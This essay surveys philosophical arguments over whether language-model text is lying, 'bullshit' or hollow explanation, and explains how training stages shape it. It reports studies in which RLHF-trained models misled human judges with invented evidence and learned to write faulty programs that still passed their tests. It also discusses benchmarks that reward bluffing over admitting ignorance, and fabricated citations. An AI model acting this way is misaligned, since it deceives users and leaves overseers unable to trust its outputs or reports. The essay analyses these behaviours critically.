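# Hollow but Plausible Text from Language Models: Lies, Bullshit and Explanations without Substance

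## Lying, bullshit and how a language model writes

A language model is a computer program that writes text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people ask them to explain things, such as why a medicine causes a rash or why a shop lost customers in the spring. The answers are nearly always fluent. Some are wrong, and a large literature deals with those. Others fail in a way that is harder to name. Suppose the shop's owner reads that her sales "reflect a complex interplay of customer preferences, market conditions and internal factors". The sentence gives her no idea why her customers left, even though nothing in it is false and nobody kept a better answer from her.

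It seems wrong to call such an answer a lie. Many people would call it "bullshit", a word that philosophers have given a fairly exact sense since the 1980s. It may also be a separate kind of text, a hollow explanation, which has the form of an explanation but lacks something an explanation needs. Choosing among these names requires definitions of lying and bullshit, and some idea of how a language model produces text.

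### What counts as a lie

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying, but most start from the traditional one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) words it this way: to lie is to make a statement that one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that the other person believe it to be true. The statement need not be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. By the traditional definition the prisoner lied, although what he said was true. Someone who believes their own false statement has made an honest error and has not lied.

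Much bad speech falls outside this definition. True statements can mislead, as in the encyclopedia's example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She answers, truthfully, that her ex has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. Careless gossip is another case, and more relevant here. A man who repeats a story that his neighbours are divorcing, without considering whether it is true, is not lying, because he does not believe the story is false.

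Some philosophers would widen the definition of lying to include the gossip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Shiffrin's view that people lie when they assert something without qualification while agnostic about its truth. But this puts the gossip in the same class as someone working hard to make people believe something false, and the two seem to be doing different things.

### Frankfurt on bullshit

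Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*, a 1986 essay that became a book in 2005, is the best-known work in the field and explains how lying differs from bullshitting. Frankfurt argues that a liar has to keep track of the truth. He must think he knows what is true in order to say something else, and to lie well he must fit his falsehood to the facts around it. A bullshitter doesn't have to keep track of the truth. He picks or makes up statements to suit his purpose, and some of them may turn out true.

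Logicians have tried to pin the contrast down. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reviews their attempts with the example of an estate agent showing a flat. The agent lies if he says that the flat has been renovated, believes that it has not, and means the customer to believe that it has. He bullshits if he praises the satisfaction of the previous tenants, whom he never knew. Written out for a statement p, the two definitions are:

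- Lie: the speaker says p to the hearer, believes not-p, and intends the hearer to believe p.
- Bullshit: the speaker says p, does not believe p, and does not believe not-p.

The second formula describes a speaker with no opinion, but Frankfurt was after a speaker who does not care about the truth, and someone can have an opinion and still not care. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, describe a Fourth of July orator who tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree to look patriotic, though she has researched it and firmly believes it is false. She is both lying and bullshitting. Some twenty years after his essay, Frankfurt accepted that the two can overlap. An advertiser who does not care what the truth is may still know it, and if he then says something he knows to be false, he is doing both. Stokke and Fallis tentatively propose that a speaker is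 not guided by the truth if she would say the same thing, for the same reasons, whether she believed it or disbelieved it. The orator meets this condition, but a man who invents a dinner with his mother to get out of an invitation does not, because if the dinner were real, that would be his reason for mentioning it.

A further difficulty is that Frankfurt's essay gives two different conditions for bullshit. In one place he calls indifference to how things really are the essence of bullshit. In another he says that the bullshitter's only indispensable mark is that "he misrepresents what he is up to". His own examples show that one condition can be met without the other.

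Fania Pascal, who knew the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s, recalled telling him after an operation on her tonsils that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He replied in disgust that she did not know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt takes the anecdote at face value and asks what she did wrong. She was not lying, since she did feel bad. To the Wittgenstein of the story, her fault was that she described her feeling without trying to get it right. Frankfurt grants that she was probably just trying to speak colourfully, and she can hardly have expected Wittgenstein to think she knew how injured dogs feel. Yet Frankfurt also says that bull sessions, in which friends try out opinions on religion or sex without standing by them, differ from bullshit precisely because nobody is pretending. By that standard, Pascal's remark barely counts as bullshit, since it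 shows indifference to accuracy but hardly any pretence.

Frankfurt counts advertising among the classic cases of bullshit, and he stresses how carefully advertisers use polling and market research to choose every word. Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, imagines an agency making a television commercial for a weight-loss pill that nobody has proved safe or effective. The commercial gives viewers the impression that scientists have vetted the pill, without ever stating it. One member of the team, Winnie, knows that the impression is false. Her colleague Edwina has thought so hard about what will sell that she has never asked whether it is true. Both are misrepresenting what they are up to, but only Edwina has ignored the facts. One could answer that Winnie is indifferent too by the test of Stokke and Fallis, if she would have run the same commercial whatever she believed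 about the pill. That may be right, but it depends on what "indifferent" means, and that question matters again when the speaker is a machine. Later writers have called bullshit "hard" if it is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and "soft" if it is not.

### How a model writes

Engineers usually call a model's mistakes hallucinations, rather than lies or bullshit. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood; others use the word for any output without support in the training data or the user's prompt. Some writers prefer confabulation, a term from neurology for the false account a patient sincerely gives to fill a gap in memory. Honest error and confabulation both imply a speaker who believes what he says, while hallucination, in the engineers' sense, describes only the output. None of these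 three terms fits the shopkeeper's answer, because it contained no falsehood.

A language model writes text one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. It takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every word or fragment that might come next. It picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on a very large set of internal numbers. Training adjusts these numbers in several stages, which reward different things.

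In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the program over an enormous collection of human writing and adjusts the numbers so that the word that came next gets a higher probability. This rewards the program for resembling the collection. It rewards truth only indirectly, because much of what people write is true and a program that predicts their writing well will reproduce many true statements. But the developer adjusts the numbers in the same way when the text repeats a common misconception.

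It would be natural to think that a collection free of errors would cure this. Kalai and colleagues show that it would not. They treat the model as a sorting device: any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability counts as valid, the rest as errors. They then prove, roughly, that

rate of errors in the model's own text ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes in sorting,

less two correction terms that are small in the cases of interest. Where the facts follow a pattern, as spelling does, sorting is easy and errors are rare. Birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the collection appear there exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least a fifth of them wrong. They asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for the first author's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Each had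 the right form for a date, which is the part that pretraining teaches well.

The next stage for most chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, and the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to imitate their ratings. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. This rewards answers that the reward model predicts people would approve of. Approval and truth overlap when raters can tell true answers from false ones, and Kalai and colleagues note that RLHF has reduced some kinds of falsehood, including conspiracy theories. When raters can't tell, they judge answers by other qualities. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns this preference. *The System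 Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters favour answers that agree with them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the gap between how correct a model's output seems to people and how correct it is. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write computer programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After RLHF, the judges approved of the output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, but its correctness hardly changed. Wrong answers also became more convincing. When the reward model was trained on a widely used collection of chatbot ratings, judges accepted 47% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 70% afterwards. The arguments for those answers included invented evidence and subtle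 causal fallacies. The models were smaller than today's leading chatbots, and judges with more time would presumably have done better, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems. However, training on human ratings still rewards output that convinces the raters, even when it is wrong.

More recently, developers have added training on answers that a computer can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem with a known solution, or writes a program that must pass a set of tests, and is rewarded only if the result is correct. Of the three training stages, only this one rewards being right. It has two limits that matter here.

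One limit is that the reward covers only what is checked. When Wen and colleagues trained their programming model, they rewarded it for passing the two simplest of each problem's tests, which averaged 34, as a stand-in for a hurried human judge. The model got better at writing faulty programs that passed the tests its human judges wrote. Similarly, checking the final number of a calculation does not by itself check the explanation above it. A question such as why a shop lost its customers usually has no answer key to check against.

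The other limit concerns questions for which the model has no good answer. Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess with probability p of being correct earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing gives a higher average score however small p is. If a wrong answer lost a point, the average would be 2p − 1, and guessing would do better than "I don't know" only when p was above one half. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests developers use to compare their models follow the first scheme, and they liken the result to students bluffing in a written exam. Frankfurt had made much the same observation about people, that bullshit is unavoidable when circumstances require someone to talk without knowing what he is talking about.

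### Judging by origin and judging by content

The claim that a model's text is bullshit because of where it comes from depends on a view of what makes anything bullshit. Frankfurt compares bullshit with a counterfeit banknote, which may be a perfect copy but is still defective because of how somebody made it. Process-based accounts like this one define bullshit by how the text came about, above all by the speaker's attitude to truth. On such an account, an accurate and informative paragraph can be bullshit.

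Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit*, pointed out that "bullshit" can also name a defect of the text, such as prose that nobody could make clear. Definitions of this type are called output-based accounts. Cohen's example is an honest person who reads some bullshit, believes it and repeats it. She cares about the truth, but what she says is still bullshit. Reitsma reports that Frankfurt accepted this second sense alongside his own. Frankfurt's essay even contains a trace of it, where he likens bullshit to "hot air", speech so empty that the speaker might as well have breathed out. This comparison is about content, and it fits the shopkeeper's answer rather well.

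*The weaponization of bullshit* (2022), a post on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics, suggests there may be a third kind of bullshit, which can be clarified and whose author is not indifferent to truth.

Whether some sentences count as bullshit depends on whether the term is defined by origin or content. A consultant who had spent a week in the shop might write the sentence about preferences, market conditions and internal factors, believing every word and trying to help. Her sentence is not bullshit on a process-based account, but the same sentence from a chatbot may be. On an output-based account, either both are bullshit or neither is.

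## The view that language models produce bullshit

Most writers who call a chatbot's text bullshit apply the word to accurate answers as well as to false or empty ones, because the program produces them all in the same way. This view grew out of a simpler complaint, that language models do not understand what they write, and took about four years to develop fully.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, called GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had presented that May, "a fluent spouter of bullshit". To test it, a colleague with access gave it the openings of short stories to continue. In one, you have a cold and cannot smell anything, you have poured a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, and you drink it because you are thirsty. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis explained that such a phrase often follows phrases like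 "you can't smell anything" in human writing. When they rewrote the story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly chose the safe option. This did not reassure them, because a user cannot know beforehand which wording will work.

By this they meant that GPT-3 had almost no grasp of how words relate to the world. They also quote a remark from the colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, that is closer to Frankfurt's idea of bullshit. He compared GPT-3 to an improvising actor who never breaks character and knows the world only from books. Such an actor doesn't care about getting an answer right and fakes it when he doesn't know. A few weeks later, the philosopher Raphaël Millière cited Frankfurt's essay in *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020), published in Nautilus.

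Later models stopped making mistakes like the one about grape juice, and critics came to base the charge on how developers train them. In *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*, written within days of ChatGPT's release, Narayanan and Kapoor (2022) argued that nothing in its training served as a source of truth, so it had learned to produce plausible text rather than true statements. They called it the greatest bullshitter ever by Frankfurt's definition. They still recommended it for debugging, where the user can check the result, for fiction, where truth doesn't matter, and for translation, where the training data contain the same texts in several languages. They also conceded that a language model had done far better than chance when researchers asked it to judge whether its own proposed answers were correct. They took this ability to be a by-product of learning to sound convincing.

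In spring 2023, the biologists Bergstrom and Ogbunu answered the objection that bullshitting takes intentions, which a program may not have. In Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting*, they agreed that somebody must have the intention, but argued that it need not be the program. If people build a program to impress its users and take no care to make its output true, the output is bullshit and the intention is theirs. Their example was ChatGPT's claim that 2.5 billion people live on Mars. Hallucinating or confabulating is a sign that something has gone wrong in a patient, but they argued that ChatGPT was doing exactly what its makers had built it to do.

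### Soft bullshit

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, turned these remarks into a worked-out argument. The three philosophers, all at the University of Glasgow, begin with the difficulty that Frankfurt gave two conditions for bullshit, indifference to truth and misrepresenting what one is up to. They solve it by treating bullshit as a genus with at least two species:

- Bullshit in general: any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
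- Hard bullshit: bullshit produced with the intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda.
- Soft bullshit: bullshit produced without that intention.

Hicks and colleagues want the general category of bullshit to be broad because some of Frankfurt's own examples involve no pretence. He discusses advertisements suggesting that Marlboro smokers are as brave as cowboys, and the advertisers can hardly have been pretending to believe that. Frankfurt also feared that bullshit would erode people's respect for the difference between true and false. Hicks and colleagues think this harm follows whether or not the speaker is hiding anything.

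They then argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whatever one thinks about machine minds. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it has none.
2. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
3. If it has some, they follow its design, and its makers designed it to produce text that people cannot tell from human writing. So it does not intend to convey truths in this case either.
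4. A speaker that does not intend to convey truths is indifferent to the truth of its utterances.
5. So ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth of its utterances, and what it produces is bullshit.

Hicks and colleagues accept that ChatGPT may be more accurate than chance, because it is built to find likely sentences and the most likely sentences are often true. This need not mean that it is in effect looking for true ones. Human bullshitters are also more accurate than chance, since a good deal of truth makes bullshit more convincing, and we don't conclude from this that they care about the truth.

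A harder problem is that rocks also don't intend to convey truths, yet they are not bullshitters. Hicks and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces meaningful sentences and appears to make statements independently of its users and designers. A book may contain bullshit that it did not come up with. They add that ChatGPT's makers, unlike those of pens or dictionaries, built it to produce text that feels true to the reader.

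This deals with the rock, but it changes the definition of soft bullshit, which was supposed to require only a lack of concern for truth. Soft bullshit now also requires the appearance of concern, which is close to the pretence that was supposed to distinguish hard bullshit. The remaining difference is that soft bullshit doesn't require anyone to intend the appearance.

The claim about design in step 3 also needs a new argument for today's models, though it was plausible for the ChatGPT of 2023. It fits pretraining well and fits much of RLHF, but it fits less well with training that rewards a model only for correct answers. Hicks and colleagues knew that OpenAI planned to train models in step-by-step reasoning. They doubted that this would solve the problem completely, and they wondered whether the result would still be a language model or some broader form of AI. Developers have since made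 such training routine.

The argument also covers only statements. Chatbots often apologize, and *Chatbot apologies* (2025) notes that nobody expects an apology to track the truth as an assertion should, so an apology made without regard for truth is not bullshit in Frankfurt's exact sense. One could widen his definition to cover apologies made without regard for who did wrong. Explanations consist mostly of statements, so the argument covers them without this change.

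### Bullshitting while being right

Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when its output is accurate, because it predicts the next piece of text in the same way whether the result is true or false. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a popular version of their argument in Scientific American, contrasts ChatGPT with Macbeth, who sees a dagger that is not there. Macbeth's eyes usually show him what is in front of him, and on this occasion they fail. ChatGPT, they argue, has no normal contact with the world that could fail, because it never tries to represent the world.

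This view implies that one correct answer is no reason for a reader to trust the next. That is sound advice about a source whose accuracy depends on something other than care for the truth. But a label that applies to everything a program writes cannot help readers tell its good answers from its bad ones. The label covers both a precise, correct account of why a bridge collapsed and a paragraph of vague phrases on the same subject, so the charge of soft bullshit does not identify whatever may be wrong with the vague paragraph in particular.

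### Who is the bullshitter?

Hicks and colleagues also consider people who present a chatbot's text as their own. Suppose a student has ChatGPT write an essay and doesn't care whether it is true, but wants the marker to believe it. They say the student is then the bullshitter and ChatGPT is a "bullshit machine". They compare this with someone filling an essay with impressive words from a thesaurus, where the essay may be bullshit but the thesaurus isn't to blame.

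They find this description incomplete, though. A student who asked for an essay on the philosophy of science and received a recipe for Bakewell tarts would not hand it in, so the student cares a little about what comes out. More importantly, someone writing with a pen has to decide every word, whereas ChatGPT composes the essay. They therefore place ChatGPT somewhere between a pen and a human bullshitter.

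The student is a convenient example because the student is acting in bad faith. Many people who use chatbots ask a question because they want to know the answer. The owner of the shop that lost its customers was one of them, and if the answer she received was bullshit, she was its audience, so the bullshitter would have to be the program or the company that made it. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), a post on a linguistics blog, settled on "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy", which is close to what Bergstrom and Ogbunu had proposed. But a proxy acts for someone, and a developer who trains a model to answer questions correctly, and partly fails, is a poor candidate for Frankfurt's bullshitter. On the proxy view, whether the output is bullshit depends on how much care the developer took.

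### The case for hard bullshit

Hicks and colleagues claim, more tentatively, that ChatGPT may itself be a hard bullshitter, which would require it to intend to mislead people about its agenda. They do not think it has intentions in quite the way people do, but they give two reasons for ascribing something similar to it.

One reason concerns ChatGPT's function. Engineers developed ChatGPT through a process rather like breeding, repeatedly adjusting the program towards the output they wanted. Philosophers who try to explain the mind through natural science have long connected the aims of human and animal mental states with functions and selection. If selection can produce aims, ChatGPT may have one too. According to Hicks and colleagues, that aim is to pass for a normal conversation partner with beliefs and purposes of its own. Often it has no such purposes, so it is misleading people about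 its agenda.

The other reason draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means ascribing beliefs and wants to a system because this helps to predict what it will do. A chess player takes this stance when she thinks that the computer wants to protect its queen. Hicks and colleagues argue that we will predict ChatGPT's behaviour better if we assume it wants to seem like a person than if we assume it wants to convey truths. They could point to a 2023 test in which researchers asked ChatGPT for evidence for some claims about biology. It supplied five references to papers that did not exist, with database numbers that belonged to other papers.

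That case fits their description well, but other cases can count against it if we judge descriptions by how well they predict. A program that wanted only to seem human would make mistakes in long multiplication, because people do. If a model reliably gives the right product, we predict its answers better by supposing that it wants to get them right. The intentional stance could therefore support one description of how models gave references in 2023 and another of how they do arithmetic today.

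Hicks and colleagues also argue that even if the program has no intentions, someone who makes or uses it is trying to mislead people about what they are reading, and that this is enough to make the output hard bullshit. This claim, too, fits the cheating student better than a company that labels its product as a chatbot. Others go further, with less hesitation. Gorrieri (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Full of Bullshit?*, reads Frankfurt's concept as a combination of indifference, deception and manipulation, and concludes that ChatGPT is a bullshit generator. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which also measures indifference to truth in language models, treats AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense.

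### Bullshit without a bullshitter

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that language models can produce bullshit without anyone intending it, and calls this "bullshit without bullshitter". On this proposal, an utterance is bullshit when its confidence depends on the impression it will make rather than on the evidence for it. Any process that rewards statements for being convincing, regardless of their accuracy, will therefore produce bullshit, whether or not anyone in it has intentions. Despite the title, DeVilling does not accuse models of lying, but of "structural indifference", which is located in the rewards.

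These rewards come from RLHF. Raters prefer confident answers, which pushes the model to assert things even when it has nothing to go on. DeVilling reports asking a commercial model in October 2024 what time it was in Tokyo. The model said 3:47 in the afternoon, then apologised and agreed when the user pointed out that it had no access to the current time. DeVilling also gives the example of a model with no access to shipping records that says a package should arrive in three to five business days, "based on typical shipping times". DeVilling calls this answer fabricated, but the example is weaker because the answer includes its basis, which may well be true.

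DeVilling's most useful argument concerns calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 70% confidence each, and 35 of them turn out to be correct. Its confidence is exactly right. If it nevertheless words every answer as a plain fact, its users will be wrong 30% of the time without any warning. So a model could contain accurate information about its own uncertainty and still write bullshit, because its training rewarded it for leaving the uncertainty out. As a remedy DeVilling proposes that developers keep an eye on the ratio

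Φ = expected confidence of the wording ÷ expected support from evidence.

A value near 1 means the wording is about as strong as the evidence allows, and a value far above 1 means it is too strong. DeVilling admits that nobody yet has a good way to measure the support, and offers the examples as illustrations rather than data.

The account's claim that truth has no influence on the reward holds only for questions on which raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

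DeVilling also differs from Hicks and colleagues about whether the problem can be fixed. If the rewards are at fault, developers can change them, and a model trained to match its confidence to its evidence would no longer produce bullshit. Hicks and colleagues blame the task of producing humanlike text, which would remain even with better rewards for confidence. Neither account explains much about the shopkeeper's answer, which was not overconfident. A sentence that attributes falling sales to "a complex interplay" of nearly everything claims so little that hardly any evidence could count against it, and its Φ would be unremarkable.

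### The argument over the word "hallucination"

Hicks and colleagues argue that it matters what people call a chatbot's errors, because investors, policymakers and the public mostly do not know how these programs work and rely on the words that others use. They give three practical reasons for dropping the term "hallucination".

The word "hallucination" misleadingly suggests that a chatbot perceives the world, or at least tries to report on it, and sometimes gets a false impression. This encourages people to overestimate what chatbots can do and to see a mind in them, as some users of the simple chatbot ELIZA did in the 1960s. The three philosophers also reject "confabulation", because it implies that the program usually remembers and only occasionally fills a gap.

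They also think that the word "hallucination" suggests the wrong remedies. If a program hallucinates sources, the natural remedy is to connect it to real ones. In their view this had not worked, because a model connected to a database uses what it finds there to make its own text more convincing, and may send the database the wrong query to begin with. Their evidence was a 2023 test in which GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, often failed to put problems into a form that the mathematical program Wolfram Alpha could accept. Models now do much harder mathematics, so the example no longer supports their argument. It was also never clear that the argument followed from calling the text "bullshit", since access to real sources can make text more accurate even when its writer is indifferent to the truth.

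Finally, they argue that the word "hallucination" shifts blame. If the program "hallucinated", its makers and users seem to have had nothing to do with the error. In 2023 a lawyer filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and it would be odd to hold the software responsible for that. This is a good reason to avoid words that describe a program as a patient, and to be careful with "bullshitter", which describes it as a person with a vice. The argument for hard bullshit even attributes something like intentions to the program, and with them a share of the blame. The phrase "bullshit machine" is better in this respect, since people know that machines have makers and owners.

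Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, would stop using the words "hallucinating", "confabulating" and "bullshitting" for chatbots. They treat all three as metaphors that use the human mind to make chatbots easier to understand. Such a metaphor can fail because the two things are not alike enough, because it is unclear which of their features correspond, or because the thing used for comparison is itself poorly understood. Their example of the last fault is "Life is hell", since people know more about life than about hell. They conclude that none of the three words helps us understand why chatbots get facts wrong, and they ask what we would lose by just calling these errors mistakes.

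We may lose very little by giving up the term "hallucination", since engineers who define it as a plausible falsehood have already removed any reference to perception. Hicks and colleagues, however, mean "bullshit" literally. They hold that ChatGPT meets the definition of soft bullshit, so anyone who disagrees has to dispute either the definition or the claim that ChatGPT meets it.

### Routledge's reply

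The political theorist Andrew Routledge argues in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025) that the view that language models produce bullshit has implausible implications and that its broader aims are incoherent. He thinks earlier critics, including Fisher and the coauthors Gunkel and Coghlan, engaged with the view on its own terms only partly or not at all. He presented his case to a wider audience in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), an article for Times Higher Education.

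Routledge points to people who are indifferent to truth but plainly not bullshitting, such as an actor rehearsing a script or someone singing a song. He says they lack an ulterior motive. Frankfurt's concern was moral. He thought that bullshitters damage institutions that depend on respect for truth, and that they do it because they are after something else. Without that motive, the concept no longer serves its purpose. According to Routledge, chatbots have no such motive. They do have biases, some due to their owners' politics, but bias is not the same as indifference to truth.

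The singer is a counterexample to the definition as Hicks and colleagues wrote it, since it covers "any utterance". They could repair it with what they said about the rock, because a song, unlike a chatbot's answer, does not look like a sincere statement of fact. The objection about motive is more serious, but it exempts only the program from the charge of bullshit. Bergstrom and Ogbunu had attributed the motive to the developers, who want to impress their users, and that commercial interest can compete with an interest in truth.

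Routledge also argues that models are not indifferent to truth, because they track it indirectly. He compares them to a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field yet helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. How well models track truth depends on the training data and on later training, but he thinks they do it well enough that calling them indifferent is misleading.

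A compass is useful because its needle points roughly to geographic north over most of the Earth. Close to the magnetic pole it does not, and the traveller cannot tell this from the needle. Similarly, likely words and true words coincide for *Romeo and Juliet*, which countless texts mention, but diverge for a birthday that appears once in the training data. The comparison thus supports Routledge for well-documented subjects and explains why a model can be wrong about obscure ones with the same assurance.

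Hicks and colleagues could accept all of this and say that the truth-tracking is incidental, just as a heart makes a thumping noise but only pumping blood is its function. Routledge uses philosophical theories of function to settle whether getting things right is part of what a language model is for, and two of these theories show why the question matters.

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. The heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a sound, because pumping explains why hearts exist. By this test, a language model's function depends on why its developer kept this version and discarded others. The reason is partly that it seems human, but developers also compare versions by how many questions they answer correctly, so correctness is part of the reason too. Hicks and colleagues relied on selection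 when they argued that ChatGPT aims to pass for a person. By the same reasoning, a model selected for correct answers aims to answer correctly, at least where the tests could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas tie an artefact's function to a plan for using it, which designers work out and pass on to users. On their theory, a chatbot offered as a source of answers has the function of answering questions, so a false answer is a malfunction. A student who wants to fill four pages by midnight has a different plan, which false answers serve as well as true ones. On either theory, the fact that a model predicts the next word is not enough to determine its function.

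Routledge's last objection is about how the word "bullshit" affects debates about education. Hicks told Times Higher Education that he hoped the word might dissuade students from using the technology. He had recently seen many more C and D marks in the first two years and thought AI was the likely cause. Sparrow and Flenady, in *Bullshit Universities* (2025), use the word in arguing against AI teachers and for smaller classes. Routledge holds that such language helps two groups whose policies he thinks will fail. Prohibitionists want to ban AI from assessed work and catch offenders with detection software, declarations and interviews. Diversionists want to set tasks that AI cannot yet do, or to go back to supervised exams. Routledge sides with the critical inclusionists, who bring AI into teaching and train students to question what it produces.

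His figures show how difficult a ban would be. In a 2025 survey, 88% of undergraduates said they had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53% a year earlier. Researchers at the University of Reading secretly submitted AI-written coursework, and 94% of it went undetected. It earned marks about half a classification above the average student's. That is hard to square with Hicks's impression, though a teacher can only form an impression of the AI use he notices. The figures do not show that the word "bullshit" did any harm, because students might do the same whatever philosophers call the output. Routledge's argument that the word is counterproductive would need evidence that it changes how universities or students behave, as would Hicks's hope that it puts students off.

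Routledge wants critics to keep criticizing, but with words for particular faults. He suggests "botlicking" for flattery and "botsplaining" for explanations that sound confident but have no basis. Unlike soft bullshit, botsplaining occurs in only some of a model's answers, so one has to read an explanation to tell whether it is botsplaining.

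## The view that a system without beliefs can neither lie nor bullshit

Routledge and the philosophers he criticizes disagree about whether ChatGPT is indifferent to truth, but both assume that it could be. A more basic objection is that it can't be, because indifference is an attitude. Someone who is indifferent to who wins an election knows that there is one and could start to care, which is why we wouldn't call a teaspoon indifferent. Wyatt, in *Output first*, reports a version of this point from Gunkel and Coghlan, that a person who bullshits is at least capable of caring about the truth, while it is highly contentious whether a language model is.

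Hicks and colleagues can answer that by "indifferent" they mean only that a speaker has no attitude to the truth of what they say. But as Fisher (2024) explains in *Large Language Models and Their Big Bullshit Potential*, their definition still requires a speaker, and on the usual view a speaker has said something only if they had the right kind of intentions. Wind in the trees can sound like a person saying "shhh" without asking for quiet, and stones on a beach may happen to form the word "hi" without greeting anyone. If a language model has no intentions either, it says nothing, so there is nothing for it to be indifferent about.

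The same reasoning implies that the model cannot lie, because lying requires making a statement. It also weakens the argument by cases for soft bullshit, because ChatGPT would not be speaking at all if it had no intentions.

Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, also thinks that recent writers have concluded too quickly that models bullshit. Tigard holds that anyone who wants to accuse a program of bullshitting should first understand how it works, what it produces and what bullshit is. According to a summary on a blog about ethics and psychology, Tigard grants that the output may resemble bullshit but denies that models have the aims Frankfurt attributed to bullshitters. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature website, likewise calls ChatGPT a "non-agentive system" to which Frankfurt's concept does not apply. Rejecting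 the word "bullshit" need not mean giving up the criticism, since the post still describes AI that simulates expertise without logical grounding as the danger.

But the comparison with wind and stones has a weakness. The shopkeeper, unlike someone looking at the stones, had asked a question and received an English sentence that looked like an answer. Other people learn things from such replies, and anyone who thinks that chatbots say nothing has to explain how.

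### Chatbots as make-believe

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that a chatbot's output is "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful". Philosophers of language have three reasons for treating the output as meaningless. Words may refer to things only when the right causal or social links connect the speaker to them. Meaning something may require an intention to communicate it. And words have their meanings by convention, which on one view only someone who could do otherwise can follow, so people drive on the left by convention but a heart does not pump blood by convention. Yet someone who asks Apple's assistant Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" has learned something. Mallory wants his view to accommodate both points.

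Mallory takes the idea from Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. Walton imagined cracks in a rock that spell out the beginning of a story about three bears. A reader who knows that nobody wrote it can still follow and enjoy the story. The cracks serve as a prop, like a doll that children imagine to be a baby, and an object can be a prop regardless of what anyone intended in making it. For Mallory, the text on the screen is also a prop, used in a game where a fictional character has answered the user's question.

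Such games can also teach people about the real world. If someone says that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot, the listener imagines a boot to find the town. Mallory thinks we use pocket calculators in a similar way. A calculator doesn't know the system of Arabic numerals, but we treat the marks on its display as answers, and we learn from them because they reliably match what we would get if we did the sum correctly. People can play the same game with a Ouija board, but they learn nothing about the world from it.

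Mallory mainly argues against the view that people who find meaning in a chatbot's text are deluded. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, reported that his secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He saw this as delusional thinking. Mallory replies that if she had taken the program for a person, she would have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and might have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks it more likely that she was like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death, and that she wanted privacy while she typed about personal matters. Mallory admits that Weizenbaum was there and he was not, and that some chatbot users do have delusions.

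If Mallory is right, a chatbot can lie or bullshit only in the way that Iago lies to Othello. We can say that the character did it, but nobody literally did. The important question for someone who wants to learn something is then whether the game is a reliable way to do so. This fits the shopkeeper's complaint quite well, since she played along to learn about her shop and learned nothing.

It is less clear that people must be either deluded or pretending. A traveller reading a departure board can think its times are usually right without believing or imagining that the board is talking to her. Much ordinary use of chatbots may be like this.

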